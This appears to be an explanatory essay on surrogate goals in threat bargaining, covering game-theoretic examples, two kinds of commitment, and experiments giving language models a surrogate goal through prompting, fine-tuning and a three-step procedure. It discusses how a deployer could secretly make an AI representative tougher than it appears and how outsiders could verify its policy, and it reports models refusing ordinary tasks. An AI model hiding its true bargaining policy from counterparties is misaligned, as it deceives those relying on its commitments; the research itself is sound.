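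The surrogate version works fully as intended only if everyone acts outside the dispute as if surrogate goals didn't exist. This would certainly be true if the caravan and the bandits had already left with binding orders when somebody unexpectedly offered them a contract to fight without weapons. It is much harder to guarantee if the merchant knows about such contracts in advance. He could secretly make his representative more aggressive. He could also come to prefer aggressive representatives over the years, perhaps without noticing, because their failures no longer hurt him much.

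### Repetition, selection and bandits who move first

The change doesn't require anyone to intend it. Suppose many merchants and many groups of bandits meet at random, each with a fixed strategy, and after each round a strategy's share of its population grows in proportion to e raised to the payoff it earned. Unarmed bandits do better than armed ones, so they spread. Once all the bandits are unarmed, merchants who resist earn 5 more than those who give in, so the ratio of resisters to the others grows by a factor of e⁵, or about 148, each round. If one merchant in a million resisted at first, about three quarters would resist after three rounds, and the bandits would eventually take up farming if they could.

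Repeated dealings between the same two parties can turn out better. If both care only about their average payoff over an endless series of trips, there is an equilibrium in which the bandits come unarmed and the caravan gives in, because the bandits threaten to bring weapons on later trips if it ever resists. A merchant who cares less about later trips may still be tempted to resist, since he gets 9 instead of 4 on that trip, and then 3 instead of 4 on every later one. He keeps giving in only if each trip counts at least 5/6 as much to him as the one before.

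The bandits can also protect themselves by visibly committing to carry weapons before the merchant gives his orders. He then tells the caravan to give in, and the bandits get 3 instead of −1. This restores the original outcome, so the harmless alternative goes unused. An imperfect commitment can also work. Suppose the merchant expects weapons but would find out in time, with probability p, if the bandits secretly left them at home. Leaving them would then give the bandits 4(1 − p) − p on average, which is less than the 3 they get from carrying weapons if p is above 1/5.

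The worst case occurs when both sides think they have moved first. The merchant orders the caravan to resist because he expects unarmed bandits. The bandits bring weapons because they expect him to notice and give in. The caravan then resists armed bandits, and both sides get −2. Without the surrogate, the caravan would have paid and nobody would have been hurt.

### Two commitments that sound alike

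One reply is that the problem goes away in isolated interactions, or when an agent changes its own goals and makes all its later decisions with the new ones. Suppose two people send lawyers to settle a dispute and sign a contract that pays each lawyer according to the payoffs of the surrogate version. Even if the lawyers know that their clients don't care about the surrogate, they earn more by bargaining as if the harm were real, so they have reason to ignore a client who asks them never to give in.

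In the surrogate version of the running game, the target might pay his lawyer 12 units minus any loss. The lawyer gets 9 if he gives in, 2 if he refuses and the threatener executes, and 12 if she backs down. The lawyer refuses only if he thinks the chance of execution is below 3/10, as the target would have originally. But even if execution were certain, the target would be 10 units better off if the lawyer refused, because he would keep his 3 and pay a fee that was 7 lower. The target could secretly offer the lawyer a little over 7 to refuse, and both would gain. The contract therefore has to rule out any other payments, and the threatener has to believe that none will be made.

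The target could also hire a more aggressive lawyer. The reply suggests that the target might use his regular lawyer, and that it is hard to tell in advance how aggressive a lawyer will be. The critic who proposed the caravan example suspects that people are better at judging this than they realise.

Another reply is that the target doesn't need the other side's agreement. The caravan can announce that it will resist toy guns exactly as often as it would have resisted real ones, and that any guard shot with a toy gun will lie down and play dead until the robbery is over. The bandits can then use toy guns if they prefer, and if they don't, nobody is worse off than before. This works only because the bandits have no interest in shooting people for its own sake. The caravan couldn't avoid losing its goods in the same way, since the goods are what the bandits want.

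The critic objected that a caravan that had made this announcement would gain by becoming more defiant. But the two sides turned out to have different commitments in mind:

- The caravan responds to unarmed bandits in the same way as it responds to armed ones.
- The caravan works out how it would respond if bandits could only come armed, and then responds in that way to all of them.

A caravan with orders to resist everyone keeps the first commitment but breaks the second, because in a world with only armed bandits the merchant would have ordered it to give in. Bandits who can tell which commitment a caravan has made should therefore leave their weapons at home only if it has made the second.

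On this view, it doesn't matter that the merchant would later like to change his orders, because being committed means that he won't. The reply compares this to Newcomb's problem, in which a reliable predictor has put a large prize in a closed box only if it expected the player to leave a smaller prize on the table. Once the box is closed, the player gains by taking both the box and the smaller prize. But players disposed to do that usually find the box empty, so it is better to be disposed to leave the smaller prize.

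The critic accepted the distinction and agreed that the second commitment would work, but he had no idea how anyone could make it. If unarmed robbery has become common, a world without it might have had quite a different history, with different merchants and different bandits. It may not even be clear who in that world counts as the same merchant. He thought the second commitment more realistic for a single, very powerful AI system, but such a system might well think of surrogate goals without human help.

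A good reputation solves only part of the problem. An institution could become known for honouring surrogate threats, so that threateners used toy guns against it and real guns against everyone else. It would then do better than its rivals. But the threateners would also need to know how often it would have resisted if nobody had invented surrogate goals, and they can't learn that from its record.

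### Language models with a surrogate goal

This counterfactual is clearer for a language model, at least in a narrow sense, because one can test how the model responds to the original threat before anyone tells it about surrogate goals. Oesterheld and colleagues use that response as the standard in their experiments. In all 101 of their scenarios, the surrogate goal is to prevent people from burning money.

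They compared four methods:

- A prompt explains surrogate goals to the model and tells it to adopt one.
- Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples, teaches the model to answer surrogate threats as it would have answered the original ones.
- A three-step procedure asks the model whether a scenario contains a surrogate threat, asks it to translate any such threat into the original one, and then asks it to respond to the translation.
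- The last method is the same procedure with a model fine-tuned for the translation step.

Each of the three steps takes place in a separate conversation, so the model that makes the decision is shown only an ordinary threat. Oesterheld and colleagues did this partly because a model may be less likely to give in to a threat it can identify as a surrogate, since no real harm would follow. The merchant faces the same temptation, which the procedure removes for the model but not for whoever deploys it.

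To measure success, they estimated two probabilities for each scenario by sampling 20 responses: the chance that the unmodified model gives in to the original threat, and the chance that the modified model gives in to the surrogate threat. They squared the difference and averaged it over the scenarios. For example, a scenario where the two chances were 50 and 40 per cent would add 0.01 to the sum. An average of 0.001 corresponds to a typical difference of about three percentage points. Comparing scenario by scenario is stricter than comparing overall rates, because the two models could give in equally often overall but to different threats.

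Some models seemed inclined never to give in to any threat, which would have let them pass the test trivially, so Oesterheld and colleagues changed the prompts to make the default behaviour more varied. They also had to tell the models not to give in to pointless threats, such as a threat to bake very salty bread, because even strong models often gave in to these as readily as to real ones.

Fine-tuning matched the original responses best, with the three-step procedure a close second and the simple prompt far behind. The ranking was the same across the models tested. Fine-tuning and the three-step procedure also left responses to original threats almost unchanged, while the simple prompt altered them. GPT-3.5 often refused to translate threats, so with that model the three-step procedure produced usable answers in only 55 of 101 scenarios. Fine-tuning worked better on a model's own earlier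 answers than on answers from the more capable GPT-4.

A surrogate goal can also have side effects. Oesterheld and colleagues wrote another 1,216 scenarios in which the model could prevent money from burning although nobody was making a threat, for instance during a bush fire. The three-step procedure shifted the models' choices by at most about 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model. Fine-tuning shifted them by about 9 points. The simple prompt shifted them by a little over 5 points if the model reasoned in writing before it answered, and by more than 10 if it didn't. The simple prompt also made Claude 3 Opus much worse at standard tests of ability, apparently because it refused more questions, but had no such effect on GPT-4. Oesterheld and colleagues prefer the three-step procedure overall, which had little or no effect on these tests.

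The paper appeared in April 2026 but tests the older models GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. The fine-tuning used only GPT-3.5 and dates from April 2024. We can probably infer little about current models from the exact percentages. The advantage of separate conversations should depend less on the model, because it comes from what information the deciding model has access to.

The experiments show that someone who wants a representative to treat the two kinds of threat alike can largely get one, but not that an opponent would believe the representative does so. Oesterheld and colleagues say that the threatener has to trust the implementation, but their experiments include no threatener who has to decide whether to trust it. The experimenters could question the model 20 times per scenario, both with and without the surrogate goal, while a threatener may see only one answer.

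The target's response to a single threat can easily mislead the threatener. Suppose again that an honest target refuses one surrogate threat in five, and that she thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the target she faces refuses all of them. If he is honest but happens to refuse the first one, her estimate rises to 36 per cent. By the earlier calculation, she would then prefer the original threat even if executing the surrogate threat did her no harm.

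The low rate of side effects makes this harder. A model that ignores burning money except when someone threatens it gives outsiders very little evidence that burning money affects its decisions, which is the tension Baumann described. The threatener could learn more by reading the code. The three-step procedure is probably easier to check than a fine-tuned model, because the translation is a separate step that she can read. But she would have to know that this code really makes the decision. The procedure also copies whatever default its owner gives it, so she would have to know that the target wasn't led to choose a tougher model, or write a tougher prompt for the final step, by knowing that the threats would be harmless.

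### What the other side could verify

The Center on Long-Term Risk's 2026 agenda treats this last problem as an open question. It quotes Oesterheld's example of a person who plans to let an AI manage his resources in 20 years and trains it differently in the meantime because he knows it will have a surrogate goal. The agenda proposes two conditions that could reassure the other side. Under participation independence, a player demands the same as if the other side had not taken part in the safe Pareto improvement. Under foreknowledge independence, the player demands the same as if he had known beforehand that the other side would not take part.

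A player can meet the first condition and fail the second. In the agenda's example, a player demands 60 per cent of a resource whether or not the other side takes part, but would have demanded only 50 per cent if he had known that the other side wouldn't take part. Similarly, the caravan resists both armed and unarmed bandits, but the merchant would have told it to give in if he had known that the bandits would come armed. So the two conditions correspond closely to the two commitments in the debate.

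The Center isn't sure the second condition is necessary. The first condition alone is enough in the program game of DiGiovanni and colleagues, given their assumptions about punishment. But players in that game can check exactly how one another's programs would have responded to other programs. Real agents may know only whether someone uses safe Pareto improvements at all, and they might bargain harder against anyone who does.

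The Center asks whether a target could remove the need for such detailed checks by giving an AI system the surrogate goal and leaving all the bargaining to it. The other side would then only have to verify the change of goals. If the system has the surrogate goal before it decides how often to refuse, it treats a clash as a loss of 10 and has no reason to be reckless. But if the target fixes the refusal policy first, he does so knowing that a clash won't hurt him. The Center therefore suggests that surrogate goals arguably work only if they come before any other bargaining commitments.

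The token games in *Promises Made, Promises Kept* are one example of promises that others can check afterward. Outsiders can hardly enforce a promise if they can't tell whether it was broken, and they seem unable to check for substitute preferences when the people with a stake in the outcome decide everything in their own heads.

The simplest promise of this kind is a promise not to take certain actions. In one example, Alice and Bob negotiate a contract, and Alice, who is a lawyer, can hide loopholes in it. Bob expects this and insists on a simple contract, which leaves them less flexibility. If Alice publicly promises not to use loopholes, Bob can accept a more complicated contract. This raises both of their payoffs by 1 for every combination of demands. Anyone who reads the contract can see whether she kept her promise.

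The caravan can check the bandits' side of the surrogate arrangement, since it can see whether they are armed. The caravan's own side is harder to check because it concerns a probability, and a single refusal is consistent with refusing one time in five or always refusing. The target could make his policy checkable by publishing his refusal rate and letting a public lottery make each decision. This would prevent him from changing the policy secretly, but he could still change it openly. If he published a rate of one half for both kinds of threat, a committed threatener would get 1 on average instead of 2.2, and nothing in the game would show that the target would have chosen one fifth without the surrogate goal. Token games would avoid this problem, but they can't improve on the running game.

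Another of the paper's proposals comes closer to the second commitment. If a player can credibly reveal what he would have done by default, perhaps because everybody knows that he meant to copy a public figure or follow the advice in a forthcoming paper, he can promise to follow a modified version of that default. In the running game, the target could promise to answer a surrogate threat with whatever a well-known adviser recommends for the original threat. The adviser would serve the same purpose as the last step of the three-step procedure.

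If both players could reveal their defaults, they could agree to replace any clash with (0, 0), which is better for both. The paper calls it a strong assumption that players can reveal their defaults, and its results take the defaults as given. But a target who knew about the agreement early enough could choose an adviser with a reputation for never giving in.
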